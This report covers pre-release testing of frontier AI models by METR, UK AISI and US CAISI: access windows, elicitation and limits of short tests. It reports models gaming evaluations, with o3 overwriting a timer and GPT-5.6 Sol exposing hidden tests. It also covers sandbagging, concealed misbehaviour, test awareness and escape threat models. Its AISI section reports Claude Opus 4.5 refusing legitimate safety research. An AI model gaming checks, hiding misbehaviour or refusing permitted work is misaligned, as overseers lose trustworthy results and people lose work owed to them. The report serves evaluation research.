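# How much time and computing outside testers get before a frontier AI model is released

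## What happens in a test before release, and what does it use up?

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, such as OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 in 2026. It can write software, explain laboratory methods and work through long tasks on a computer with little supervision. Its developer, the company that trained it, does not know in advance exactly how well it can do these things. Developers therefore test new models for dangerous capabilities before the public can use them, and they often let government institutes and independent organisations run their own tests. This is usually called pre-deployment testing.

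Most testing before release concerns a few dangers. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) concentrates on cyberattacks and on chemical and biological weapons because they could do especially great harm, according to its October 2024 account of its methods, *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*. Other dangers don't require a malicious user. In its report on OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, the American nonprofit METR considered whether a model could speed up the development of its own successors by automating AI research, or copy itself and keep running outside anyone's control.

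Developers use test results to decide which safeguards a model needs. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members are developers, says that a developer usually sets a threshold, such as substantial help with making a biological weapon, and that if a model crosses it, the developer must add extra protections and judge them sufficient before going ahead. If a test misses the capability, the developer may never add or assess those protections.

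Outside testers can find problems that developers miss, even though developers know their own models best. Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026) write in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* that the pace and commercial pressure of the business can leave even a well-meaning developer with blind spots. Outsiders can also bring methods the developer did not think of. In some fields they know more, since few AI companies employ many weapons specialists, and a government can draw on classified knowledge that no company holds.

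### Who the outside testers are

Two government bodies do much of this work. AISI began in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and took its present name in February 2025. Hurel and colleagues count 30 models it assessed between 2023 and 2025. Its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), belongs to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Department of Commerce. CAISI's testing agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI date from August 2024, according to MeriTalk, a government technology news outlet. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed agreements in May 2026. By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*.

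The independent testers are smaller and more specialised. METR measures what AI agents can do on a computer, from small code edits to autonomous research. Apollo Research looks for scheming, in which a model covertly pursues goals its developer did not intend. Irregular tests models' hacking ability, and SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, tests for knowledge that could help someone make a biological weapon. The Frontier Model Forum says that few organisations can do such work rigorously and securely, and that few people combine skill in testing AI with deep knowledge of a field like biology.

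Financial ties to developers complicate a tester's independence. METR takes no payment from developers for its evaluations and is funded mainly by donations, but it accepts free access and large numbers of free tokens. (A token is a word or part of a word, the unit in which companies measure and price the use of a model.) Free tokens spare the tester the cost of using an unreleased model, but the developer still controls how much the tester can use it.

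### One test, from contract to release

A test starts with a contract. METR evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol under a standard non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve what METR (2026) published about it. The same condition applied to the GPT-5.1-Codex-Max report seven months earlier.

Good testers do a lot of work before they see the model. AISI designs its experiments, has them reviewed, and drafts the report, including the headline statements it expects to make, before it starts connecting a new model. It does this because time is scarce after that point.

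Then the developer opens access, usually through an API, which lets the tester's software send requests to a model running on the developer's machines. This model is a checkpoint, a version saved at some point in training, and it may differ from the version the public later gets. Testers sometimes get several versions. For GPT-5.6 Sol, METR had the final checkpoint, a "railfree" version (the name suggests one without guardrails) and the model's raw chain of thought, the working it writes out before it answers. A tester may also receive a helpful-only model, which the developer has not trained to refuse harmful requests.

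The tester next connects the model to a harness, the software that sets up tasks, runs the model on them, records the runs and scores them. The harness includes a scaffold, which lets the model use tools and act over many steps instead of answering one question at a time. AISI has offered its harness, Inspect, for free since May 2024, but testers also need a sealed environment to run the model's code, which is untrusted. Somebody has to manage and audit the calls to the developer's API, and the tasks need computers to run on. A new model can also behave differently from the last one in the same scaffold, which is presumably why OpenAI gave METR a setup guide for its coding agent, Codex.

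Engineers first try a few tasks to check whether all this works, and at first it often doesn't. The model may call a tool in a format that the scaffold cannot read, or a long run may stop halfway when it hits a limit on requests. If these faults weren't fixed, they would be recorded as failures by the model, so engineers fix them and try again. They also adjust the prompts and tools to suit the new model.

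The full runs begin only after that. Many are automatic. In some, the model answers a set of questions and another model grades the answers against an expert's marking scheme. In others, called "capture the flag" exercises, the model must break into a computer system to find a hidden string of text. Other runs need people, as in expert red teaming, where specialists probe the model by hand. AISI says that this usually covers fewer areas and tries each scenario only once. The slowest design is the human uplift study, which compares how well people do a task with the model and with ordinary tools such as internet search.

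Somebody still has to read the transcripts, the records of what the model wrote and did, to interpret the scores. A zero can mean that the model couldn't do the task or that it refused. A pass can mean that it found a shortcut the task's author had overlooked. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) point out in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that access to the chain of thought helps with such cases, because the reasoning can show whether a poor result reflects a real limit in the model's ability.

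Finally, the testers check their results and report to the developer, ideally early enough for it to act on them. The developer may strengthen a safeguard, delay the release, or go ahead as planned. It normally publishes a system card, its own report on the model's testing and safety. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 is typical and focuses on the evaluations made before release. METR often publishes a separate report. Under the voluntary arrangements, the developer decides whether to release the model, and AISI itself considers the science too young for an outside test to certify that a model is safe.

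### What can run short

Four things limit how much of this a tester can do: days, queries and computing, engineering effort, and depth of access.

Time is the most visible resource that a test uses. Charnock and colleagues judge that testers with three weeks or less can usually find only the obvious problems. These testers rely on existing tools and public benchmarks, and they don't have time to build a scaffold for the particular model or to repeat tests that failed.

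Queries are the requests a tester sends to the model. The developer may set a query quota, which limits the number of requests or tokens per minute or per day. The tester also sets an inference budget, which limits the tokens, attempts or money the model may use on one task. The number of attempts affects what a test finds. If a model succeeds at a certain attack once in twenty tries on average, a tester who allows ten tries has about a 60% chance of seeing no success (0.95^10 ≈ 0.6). With sixty tries, that chance falls below 5%. An attacker who can keep trying for months is more like the tester who allows sixty.

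Engineering effort is the time skilled people spend working on the harness and scaffold, dealing with faults and reading transcripts. A longer testing window does not automatically provide more of that time. Charnock and colleagues argue for longer windows on the assumption that the number of staff stays the same, so each extra day adds expert hours. A tester that is also working on three other models may not be able to keep the same number of staff on the test.

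Depth of access is what the tester can see and change. With black-box access, testers send requests and read the answers, sometimes with the chain of thought. Grey-box access adds a partial view of the model's workings, such as the probability it gave to each possible next word, or the ability to fine-tune the model, that is, train it further on the tester's own examples. White-box access gives testers full access to the model's internals. Charnock and colleagues classify access to a helpful-only model as black-box, since the tester only queries it, but using such a model can make a large difference to a test for weapons knowledge.

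To some extent a tester can trade one of these for another. Someone with a helpful-only model doesn't have to spend days looking for ways around refusals. A tester who can see word probabilities gets a more precise estimate from the same number of queries. A tester with shallow access needs more of everything else to reach the same confidence. The number of days is therefore hard to interpret without knowing what the tester could do in that time.

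### Elicitation, and why a low score settles little

Elicitation means getting a model to show the most it can do. The methods AISI lists are rewording prompts, adjusting settings such as how much randomness the model uses, fine-tuning, getting past safeguards, and building a better scaffold, for example one that gives the model internet access or queries it repeatedly. All of them take time, and the right combination differs from model to model.

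Suppose a model would solve 60 of 100 hacking tasks for a tester who spent a month on prompts and tools, but solves only 35 for a tester who has a week. The score of 35 is a lower bound on what the model can do. The shortfall of 25 tasks is called under-elicitation, and the second tester cannot tell from the score how large it is or whether it exists.

A high score on a realistic test can establish that a model is dangerous, even if the tester worked quickly and with crude tools. A low score is evidence that the model is not dangerous only to the extent that the tester drew out its abilities, and users keep finding new ways to do that after release. AISI wrote in 2024 that it had "a long way to go" before it could claim to come close to what a well-motivated actor could get out of a model.

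A test result is a lower bound on a model's capabilities only if the successes are genuine. Scores can be too high if testers tune their prompts on the same tasks they later score, so AISI keeps the two sets of tasks separate. Faulty grading and unnoticed shortcuts can also inflate scores. A rushed test can therefore overstate or understate a model's capabilities, although missing a dangerous capability is the greater worry.

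### The access window and the working test days

When a developer or tester does publish a duration, it is usually the access window, meaning the calendar period during which the tester could use the unreleased model. The working test days, the days within that window that the tester spends testing, can be far fewer.

Suppose a developer gives outside testers access for 14 calendar days, starting on a Monday. Only 10 of those are business days. The testers spend the first two connecting their harness and fixing faults found in trial runs. In the second week, the developer replaces the checkpoint with a newer one, and the testers spend a day repeating the setup checks. They spend the last two business days checking results and writing the report. That leaves five days for testing, and some of the results from those days are for the older checkpoint, which the developer won't release.

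Setup and reporting take about as long for a short test as for a long one. If the same tester had only one week, the five days of overhead would fill all five business days and leave no time for testing. Halving the window can therefore remove far more than half of the testing time. In practice, testers would work through the weekend, leave jobs running overnight or cut the checking, and AISI drafts reports beforehand, which moves part of the overhead outside the window.

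AISI's planning figures fit this pattern. It estimated that its lightest tests, which are fully automatic, would take a few days, or one to two weeks with quality checks and reporting included. Tests with manual elicitation and some expert probing would take one to two weeks. The deepest tests, with full red teaming and sometimes human uplift studies, would take several weeks. AISI described these tiers as an ideal that it was still working towards.

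A longer window also has drawbacks for developers, who must assign staff to support it and may have to delay the release. Charnock and colleagues add that the model may change a good deal during the window, leaving the tester with thorough results about an outdated version.

### Voluntary tests, unpublished durations

Most of this testing has happened because developers agreed to it. The clearest contrast is the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which commits the companies that sign it to give outside testers adequate time, and names at least 20 business days for most model evaluations. In the United States, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, an executive order of 2 June 2026, asked officials to design a voluntary framework under which developers would give the government access for up to 30 days. The order sets no minimum,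 and the access period ends when the developer plans to release the model to other trusted partners, which may be well before the public gets it. The order also states that it authorises no mandatory licence or clearance. The administration finalised the framework in August but had still not published it in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). Later that month, six American companies signed a White House accord, also voluntary, according to Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) in *AISN #83*.

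Voluntary testing arrangements are usually confidential, and many test durations have never become public. METR shares information about unreleased models, including the evaluation timeline and the developer's name, only with the researchers directly involved, who use code names (METR, 2026). AISI gives each main company and each exercise its own code name. NIST's announcement of more than 40 CAISI evaluations gives no duration for any of them. METR has published more than most testers. METR's *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control* lists 15 evaluation reports from March 2023 to September 2026, 12 of them in partnership with a developer.

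## How long did METR have with each model, and what did it say it could not conclude?

METR's main measurement of a model, the time horizon, takes at least one to two weeks of calendar time. METR researchers Ziegler, Barnes and Chan (2025) introduced it with colleagues in March 2025. METR first times skilled people on software tasks, some short and some lasting many hours. It then has the model attempt the same tasks and fits a curve to the results that gives the model's chance of success at each task length. If a task takes a person t hours, that chance is 1/(1 + (t/h)^b), where b controls how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer and h is the time horizon, the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. The time horizon describes how hard the tasks are, and the model usually finishes them several times faster than a person would.

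Running the tasks takes up little of those one to two weeks. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, staff first get the model working on a small set of practice tasks. They then launch six runs of every task, about 1,000 runs in all. In theory these finish in about a day, but staff often have to restart runs because the infrastructure breaks or a task needs repair. Software and people then check the runs for cheating, and several reviewers decide how to score the runs in which the model cheated. METR doesn't have the capacity to do this for every model. In 2026 it had no time horizon for Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 or GPT-5.5.

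The table lists the access METR had in its main evaluations with developers since August 2024. Figures labelled "reported" come from secondhand accounts. The others come from METR or the developer, except the entry for Claude Mythos Preview, which comes from a news report.

| Model | Developer | METR's results published | METR's access |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | OpenAI | September 2024 | 13 days (reported) |
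| o1-preview | OpenAI | September 2024 | 7 days (reported) |
| GPT-4.5 | OpenAI | February 2025 | from one week before release |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Anthropic | April 2025 | mostly one week (reported) |
| o3 and o4-mini | OpenAI | April 2025 | 15 days, or three weeks (reported) |
| GPT-5 | OpenAI | August 2025 | from four weeks before release, with three weeks of testing (reported) |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | OpenAI | November 2025 | two weeks |
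| Claude Mythos Preview | Anthropic | May 2026 | a "limited" window in March |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Anthropic | June 2026 | no duration given |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | June 2026 | no duration given |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | Anthropic | September 2026 | 10 business days |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | September 2026 | 10 business days |

### o1-preview: the score was still rising when time ran out

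OpenAI reportedly gave METR o1-mini on 28 August 2024 and the stronger o1-preview on 3 September. METR stopped testing on 9 September, which left five working days for o1-preview. OpenAI released both models on 12 September.

METR found that on tasks measuring autonomy and AI research skills, neither model beat the best public model it had already tested. But it said it could not confidently put an upper bound on what the two models could do. Staff who looked at the models' work saw strong reasoning and planning, which the scores did not reflect. A small amount of work on the scaffold had raised performance substantially, and many of the remaining failures still looked fixable.

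METR classed about 70% of the failures as spurious, meaning that they seemed to come from problems such as badly formatted tool calls rather than a lack of ability. The category was broad, and not all of the problems in it were easy to fix. With earlier models, a small amount of effort had fixed about half of such problems.

Suppose, for illustration, that a model fails 60 of 100 tasks, that 70% of those failures (42) are spurious, and that half of the spurious ones (21) are easy to fix. If the model passed all 21 after the fixes, its score would rise from 40 to 61. It might pass far fewer, because a model that makes its tool calls correctly can still fail the task. METR did not have time to find out. Both models are long obsolete, but the problem recurred with later ones.

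### GPT-4.5 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet

METR got an earlier checkpoint of GPT-4.5 a week before the model's release in February 2025. OpenAI also supplied some technical background and part of its benchmark results. METR ran what it called a preliminary set of evaluations and placed the model somewhere between GPT-4o and o1, which agreed with OpenAI's findings. This agreement is some reassurance that METR's result was not badly wrong despite the short testing time, but less than it might seem, because both organisations could have missed the same thing and METR had seen some of OpenAI's results.

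METR reportedly did most of its work on Claude 3.7 Sonnet within one week. Its main result was a time horizon of about 50 minutes, which Ziegler and colleagues used as their example of what current models could do. METR's report came out on 4 April 2025, more than a month after Anthropic released the model, so it could not have affected the release.

### o3: three weeks or 15 days?

For o3 and o4-mini, METR's account reportedly gives three weeks, while OpenAI's system card gives 15 days for METR's work. The system card doesn't specify whether these are business days or calendar days. If they are business days, both figures may describe the same period, since three weeks contain 15 business days. Alternatively, access may have opened three weeks before release, with METR testing for 15 calendar days of that time. A reader who takes 15 days to mean just over two weeks could therefore be underestimating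 the window by almost a third.

METR tested earlier checkpoints, and OpenAI again shared some internal results and helped METR interpret its own. METR measured time horizons of about an hour and a half for o3 and an hour and a quarter for o4-mini. These were longer than those of any other public model and longer than METR had projected from past trends.

METR thought even these figures were probably too low. In a remark quoted in TechCrunch's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time to test*, it said it had tested the model in a relatively short time with only simple scaffolds, and that it expected more elicitation to produce higher scores. The result was therefore a lower bound, and it already exceeded the forecast. The test gave a clear warning that capabilities were growing faster than expected, which is about as much as a rushed test can do, but it did not show how far they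 extended.

In METR's test, o3 tried to cheat in about 1% of attempts, a problem that got much worse in 2026. One task asked it to make code run faster, and in 5 of 24 experiments it tampered with the scoring function instead, for example by overwriting the timer so that it recorded an implausibly short run. METR scored successful cheats as zero. It also looked for signs of sandbagging, where a model deliberately does worse than it can, and noticed none in o3's outputs, but cautioned that sandbagging might not be visible there. Detecting it reliably would probably take access to the model's internal reasoning.

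### GPT-5: asking the developer what a test can't show

METR got that access with GPT-5, and the window was reportedly its longest. OpenAI opened access four weeks before the release on 7 August 2025, and METR tested for three weeks. It measured a time horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes.

That number could have been too low for several reasons, which METR checked separately. GPT-5 might have underperformed on purpose, so METR had an AI system read its reasoning. According to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025), the reading helped METR conclude that strategic underperformance was unlikely, and it also caught many cases of cheating. Some tasks might have been broken or unfair, so staff read failed runs to see whether the model or the task was at fault. When METR later recalculated GPT-5's result without seven tasks it had found faulty, the time horizon rose by about 28%, to just under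 three hours.

METR could not rule out some other possible errors by testing. OpenAI might have known of a prompting method or an internal tool that made GPT-5 much better. It might have trained the model in a way that suppressed certain abilities, or that taught it to keep suspicious thoughts out of its written reasoning. METR therefore sent OpenAI an "assurance checklist" of the assumptions behind its assessment and asked whether they were true.

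METR left the exact wording for GPT-5 out of its public report, but it published a summary of OpenAI's answers for the next model it assessed, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. OpenAI said it had not artificially suppressed relevant capabilities or put direct training pressure on the model to hide misaligned reasoning. It said it knew of no evidence that would directly contradict METR's core results, and that it had shared any elicitation technique or internal tool known to improve performance drastically. According to OpenAI, the capabilities METR measured fitted the trend it expected from the increase in training compute. OpenAI also said it didn't rely on the model for critical safety work or let it perform security-critical functions without some human oversight.

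A tester can learn things from these answers that extra days of testing would not easily reveal. An outside tester could spend a month on prompts and never find a method that the developer's own engineers use every day. If the developer states that no such method exists, the tester can record that the conclusion depends on this, and anyone who later learns otherwise knows which conclusion to withdraw. But METR had to take OpenAI's word for it. METR said it had not verified the statements and was assuming they were true, and even an honest developer can be mistaken about its own model.

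With this evidence, METR concluded more about GPT-5 than it had about o3. It judged that development beyond GPT-5 was unlikely to be dangerous through automated AI research or through models copying themselves and escaping control, as long as the next improvement was no larger than the one from o3 to GPT-5. METR later admitted that this condition was somewhat circular, because it defined the forecast by the size of the capability gain, and switched to a six-month period.

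### GPT-5.1-Codex-Max: two weeks, day by day

METR published a dated log for this evaluation, and it shows how little of a two-week window can produce usable results.

- **4 November 2025:** METR received an early checkpoint.
- **5 November:** OpenAI added a version with visible reasoning, and METR sent its checklist.
- **7 November:** METR received a second checkpoint.
- **10 November:** OpenAI answered the most critical questions on the checklist.
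- **11 November:** OpenAI told METR that the second checkpoint was the final one.
- **12 November:** OpenAI told METR that a bug might have affected that checkpoint and that METR should ideally run its evaluations again.
- **14 November:** METR sent OpenAI a preliminary report.

The published results date from after the bug notice, except those METR says come from the early checkpoint. METR therefore had about three working days to repeat its tests before it sent OpenAI the first draft, and another three before it published on 19 November. It could do this because its standard evaluation needs only about a day of computing when nothing breaks, and because it had presumably spent the first week getting the model to work with its tools. A tester still setting up on 12 November would have had very little to report.

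OpenAI provided access to the model's reasoning only through a connection without "zero data retention", the arrangement under which a company keeps no copy of what a user sends. METR requires that arrangement for its private tasks, since a leaked task could end up in a future model's training data. This is probably why METR examined only 81 transcripts with visible reasoning, and why none of them came from its largest set of tasks. It found no sign of sandbagging in them, but called the sample very limited and said it hoped to read the reasoning from all its main runs in future.

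METR estimated the model's time horizon at 2 hours 42 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 75 minutes to 5 hours 50 minutes. Leaving out the seven faulty tasks raised the estimate to 3 hours 28 minutes. Counting the model's cheating as success raised it to about 3 hours 48 minutes, and doing both raised it to 5 hours 15 minutes. METR also tried OpenAI's own Codex scaffold, in case METR's default scaffold was limiting the model's performance, but with Codex the horizon fell below an hour. METR also gave the model two programming projects that would take a skilled person more than 20 hours each, and the model failed all five attempts at both.

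The estimate could have been off by a factor of two without changing METR's conclusion, because the model was so far below the level METR worried about. METR had projected the trend forward on pessimistic assumptions, including that OpenAI might already have had an equally good model in internal use 60 days earlier, and got a worst case of 13 hours 25 minutes by April 2026. To be safe, it set its ceiling at 20 hours, and considered even that too low for a catastrophe of the kinds it was assessing. However, METR could not rule out a sudden break in the trend.

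A short test is much less of a problem when there is that much room for error, but by the following spring there was less room.

### Claude Mythos Preview and Mythos 5: too few hard tasks

METR had an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview for a limited time in March 2026, according to The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos*. METR estimated a time horizon of at least 16 hours, with a confidence interval from 8.5 to 55 hours. The lower end of that range was above the best estimate for any model METR tested in 2025.

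When METR added the result to its public chart in May, it also added a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks. METR had already acknowledged in its *Progress Report September-November 2025* (2025) that most of the tasks behind the original calculations took people eight hours or less, and that frontier models could already do many of them. Once a model passes nearly every task, the test can't distinguish a 20-hour model from a 100-hour one. A longer access window doesn't help unless the tester spends it writing harder tasks. Harder tasks take a long time to prepare, partly because METR usually has to pay skilled people to complete each one before it knows how long the task takes.

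METR ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks, hoping to get a quick upper bound on what the model could do, but could not set one (METR, 2026). The model solved some tasks that no public model had solved in METR's earlier tests, and METR concluded that it would need more hard tasks to set a bound by testing alone. It still thought the model probably could not fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks. It based this judgement partly on weaknesses it had seen, such as misread instructions and poor choices about which results mattered, and partly on a small amount of information from Anthropic. METR added that a more confident assessment would take more time, more evaluations and more information from the developer.

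Harder tasks would help only for a while. METR's report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max cites a recent trend in which the time horizon doubles every four months. At that pace, a set of tasks twice as hard would stay useful for about four months longer. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues warned that the capabilities relevant to AI research were getting harder to measure (*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, 2026).

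### GPT-5.6 Sol: 11 hours, 71 hours or more than 270

In June 2026 OpenAI gave METR unusually good access to GPT-5.6 Sol, including the "railfree" version, the raw reasoning, and updated answers to key points on a risk questionnaire. METR still couldn't produce a time horizon it trusted, because the model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same standard scaffold.

Some of the cheating was skilled work. On one task the model hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed what was in a secret set of tests. On another it extracted hidden source code that spelled out the expected answer. METR then had to decide what such a run was worth, and the estimate depended almost entirely on the decision:

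| How METR scored a cheating attempt | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As a failure (its standard method) | about 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out of the data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As a success | more than 270 hours | METR gave none |

The upper end of the middle interval is more than five years of full-time human work, so the data don't provide a useful upper limit. The choice between failure and success changed the estimate by a factor of more than 20 for this model, compared with 1.4 for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max.

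None of the scoring rules is clearly right, because a run in which the model cheated doesn't show whether it could have done the task honestly. Counting the run as a failure may underrate the model, while counting it as a success gives the model credit for work it didn't do. Excluding such runs left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that matter most at this level. METR did not consider any of the three numbers a robust measurement.

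More time would probably have helped somewhat. METR could have closed the loopholes it found and rerun those tasks, and it thinks the wording of prompts and instructions affects how often a model cheats. But a model this good at finding loopholes may well find new ones, and the upper two estimates were far beyond the range in which METR trusts its tasks. More days with the same tasks would mostly have produced more runs with the same ambiguity. METR lacked long tasks that are hard to cheat on, and those have to exist before the access window opens.

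Even so, METR did not believe that GPT-5.6 Sol could fully automate AI research, or that it met the "Critical" threshold for self-improvement in OpenAI's safety framework. METR based this judgement mainly on benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend, rather than on its own measurement.

OpenAI had told METR about incidents in which the model misbehaved and concealed it. METR took some comfort from this, since it suggested that OpenAI would notice worse behaviour too. But METR also noted that if a future model showed less misbehaviour, it might have become safer or it might have learned to avoid detection. METR said that no ordinary test before release could tell which, and that finding out requires deep access to the developer's internal systems.

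### Ten business days in autumn 2026

Anthropic gave METR 10 business days each with Claude Mythos 5.1 and Claude Opus 5.5. That is about as long as METR had with GPT-5.1-Codex-Max a year earlier, and half the 20 business days that the EU's code of practice names for most evaluations.

METR's assessment of Mythos 5.1 relied primarily on information from Anthropic and on what METR already knew about earlier models. Anthropic supplied scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with a staff member who tracks how AI affects the company's research. METR (2026) supplemented this with only a small number of its own evaluations, run with the model's reasoning visible. One was an open-ended research project with a written report, and another was a budget version of a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible.

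For Opus 5.5, METR (2026) used five tasks and again called its evaluation preliminary. It examined whether the model would dramatically accelerate AI research at Anthropic, and whether AI had already done so during the model's development. METR did not try to verify whether the model complied with any threshold in Anthropic's policies, and it did not assess the model's alignment.

This seems a sensible use of two weeks. A developer has months of results from its own model, and a tester who can see 212 benchmark scores doesn't need to spend its time reproducing them. But relying on the developer's results makes METR's assessment less independent. METR can notice if the results are inconsistent with each other or with its own few tests, but it can't easily notice what a developer has left out.

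For the next model, Claude Mythos 5.2, METR (2026) dated its observations 23 September, nearly seven weeks before Anthropic released the model on 9 November. This gave Anthropic plenty of time to act on the findings, but it also meant that METR had tested an early snapshot. METR judged the model a substantial step above Claude Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable answers. It was uncertain about full automation of AI research, but thought it unlikely. By the time of the release, METR had finished a company-wide assessment of Anthropic that drew on much more internal information, and it referred readers to that assessment for its broader view.

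### What METR may publish

The developer reviewed each of METR's published caveats before publication. For the OpenAI evaluations under a non-disclosure agreement, METR had an informal understanding that OpenAI would check for confidential information but would not approve METR's conclusions about safety. METR says it did not change its conclusions or tone because of the review, and that it can freely publish anything that depends only on public access or information. But OpenAI could legally block any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information, so METR told readers not to treat these evaluations as robust formal oversight.

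METR has sometimes described what it left out. For GPT-5, METR's Lucas Sato said it had omitted details of the assurance checklist, some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and context about an interim report that METR had sent OpenAI on 1 August, six days before the release. He said none of this affected the conclusions.

Under slightly different terms with Anthropic in autumn 2026, METR wrote the first draft of each summary, and Anthropic could review and edit it before METR signed off on the version that went into the system card. For the company-wide assessment, METR could also disclose whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether METR's findings depended on the redacted material. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

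## How long did government institutes have?

Unlike METR, AISI and CAISI seldom publish the dates of their tests, and most public information about their access comes from developers' system cards. *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, by miclchen, collects the publicly stated durations of outside tests up to April 2026. miclchen used an AI model for the research and checked parts of it by hand. The collection includes a government institute for only three releases, all from Anthropic: Claude Sonnet 4.5, Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.6. Both institutes also tested GPT-5, OpenAI's o1 and an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but the collection gives no durations for those tests.

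| Model and release | Institute | Subject of the test | Time before release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, October 2024 | AISI and CAISI | biology, hacking, software, safeguards | "limited", with no number of days |
| o1, December 2024 | AISI and CAISI | biology, hacking, software | "limited", with no number of days |
| GPT-5, August 2025 | AISI and CAISI | hacking, biology and chemistry, safeguards | at most three weeks for any outside tester |
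| Claude Sonnet 4.5, September 2025 | AISI | misalignment | access from seven days before release |
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | AISI | sabotage of safety research | 8 days |
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | CAISI | biology | one week, with at least two to three days of red teaming |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | AISI | sabotage of safety research | 3 working days |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | CAISI | biology | one week |
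| Claude Mythos 5.1, September 2026 | AISI | none | no access (reported) |

Each duration for the Opus models covers a single test, so an institute may have had more time with the model in total. For example, AISI spent its three working days with Opus 4.6 only on sabotage, and could have had separate access for other work. Even so, these tests are short compared with AISI's own planning figures.

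### The joint tests of 2024

In late 2024 AISI and CAISI (then the US AI Safety Institute) worked together to test the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released on 22 October, and o1, released on 5 December. They ran separate tests on each model over the same period and gave the developer their findings before the release. The institutes have published more detail about these two tests than about most later ones.

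NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic's Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet* reports unremarkable results for Sonnet in most areas. In CAISI's tests, it solved 13 of 40 public hacking challenges, one fewer than the best of three older models. AISI used 47 challenges, 32 of them private. Sonnet solved 36% of the challenges that AISI rated "apprentice" level, compared with 29% for the best older model. Both institutes also found that they could routinely get past the model's safeguards.

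In biology, Sonnet's results depended on whether it could use bioinformatics software. On multiple-choice questions about research tasks, it did about as well as the older models and, in most cases, much worse than human experts. When CAISI piloted a method that let it use the software, its scores rose and sometimes passed the experts'. A team without time to try the software would have reported only the lower scores.

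The institutes found that o1 had trouble calling tools and formatting its output, the same kind of problem METR had with o1-preview three months earlier. They adjusted their prompts, added simple ways for the agent to recover from errors, and published the scores it got with those fixes. NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model* warns that a version better optimised for tool use might do better on many of the tests.

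At the end of both reports, the institutes said readers should treat the findings as preliminary because the testing took place "in a limited time period with finite resources". They added that more time or resources could have widened the findings and the conclusions.

Comparing two of the tests gives a rough idea of how preliminary the findings were. In the o1 test, the institutes compared o1 with o1-preview, GPT-4o and the two versions of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They had scored the same four models in the Sonnet test about six weeks earlier. If the measurements were stable, the best score among those four should have been about the same in both tests.

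| Test | Best of the four in the Sonnet test | Best of the same four in the o1 test |
|---|---|---|
| AISI, apprentice-level hacking | 36% | 46% |
| AISI, general reasoning | 47% | 58% |
| AISI, software engineering | 66% | 67% |
| CAISI, improving an AI model | 57% | 49% |
| CAISI, hacking | 35% | 35% |

Two of the five are almost unchanged, but the other three changed by 8 to 11 points. The institutes may have improved their agents between the two tests, changed some settings or tasks, or got different results by chance in a small number of runs. These changes are as large as some of the differences they reported between models. AISI found o1 ten points worse than the best older model at apprentice-level hacking, while CAISI found it ten points better than the best older model on its own challenges. On CAISI's challenges, o1 solved everything that any of the older models had solved, plus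 three cryptography problems that none of them had. With a few more weeks, the institutes could have swapped tasks and agents to find out why they disagreed.

### A week or less with three Claude models

By autumn 2025 AISI was also testing for misalignment, meaning a tendency to pursue goals the developer did not intend. It got an early snapshot of Claude Sonnet 4.5 on Monday 22 September 2025, according to the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI developers on safety. Anthropic released the model the following Monday, 29 September, so AISI had at most five working days. It looked for behaviour such as self-preservation and for signs that the model could tell it was being tested. It also varied the test environment to see which features mattered. In its system card, as quoted by miclchen, Anthropic described the arrangement as "fairly short notice" with "very rapid turnaround".

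The next test was a little longer and had a narrower aim. AISI tested whether Claude Opus 4.5 would sabotage AI safety research if Anthropic used it as a coding assistant inside the company. Testing started on 13 November 2025 and lasted 8 days, according to AISI's summary for the Opus 4.5 system card. These were probably calendar days, six of them working days, since eight working days would have lasted until the release on 24 November.

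AISI found no sabotage, but the model often refused to help with safety research it called inappropriate or concerning, including work on limiting models' autonomy. Souly, Kirk and colleagues report the same pattern in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* and found no confirmed sabotage in any of the four frontier models they tested.

AISI called its result "initial evidence" and noted that it had tried only a limited set of scenarios, had tested only for sabotage of safety research, and that the model might have behaved well because it recognised a test. Anthropic added that the released version refused somewhat less than the snapshot AISI had tested, and remarked somewhat more often that it might be in a test. Anthropic had seen no significant change in sabotage-related behaviour, so it expected AISI would get the same result with the final model.

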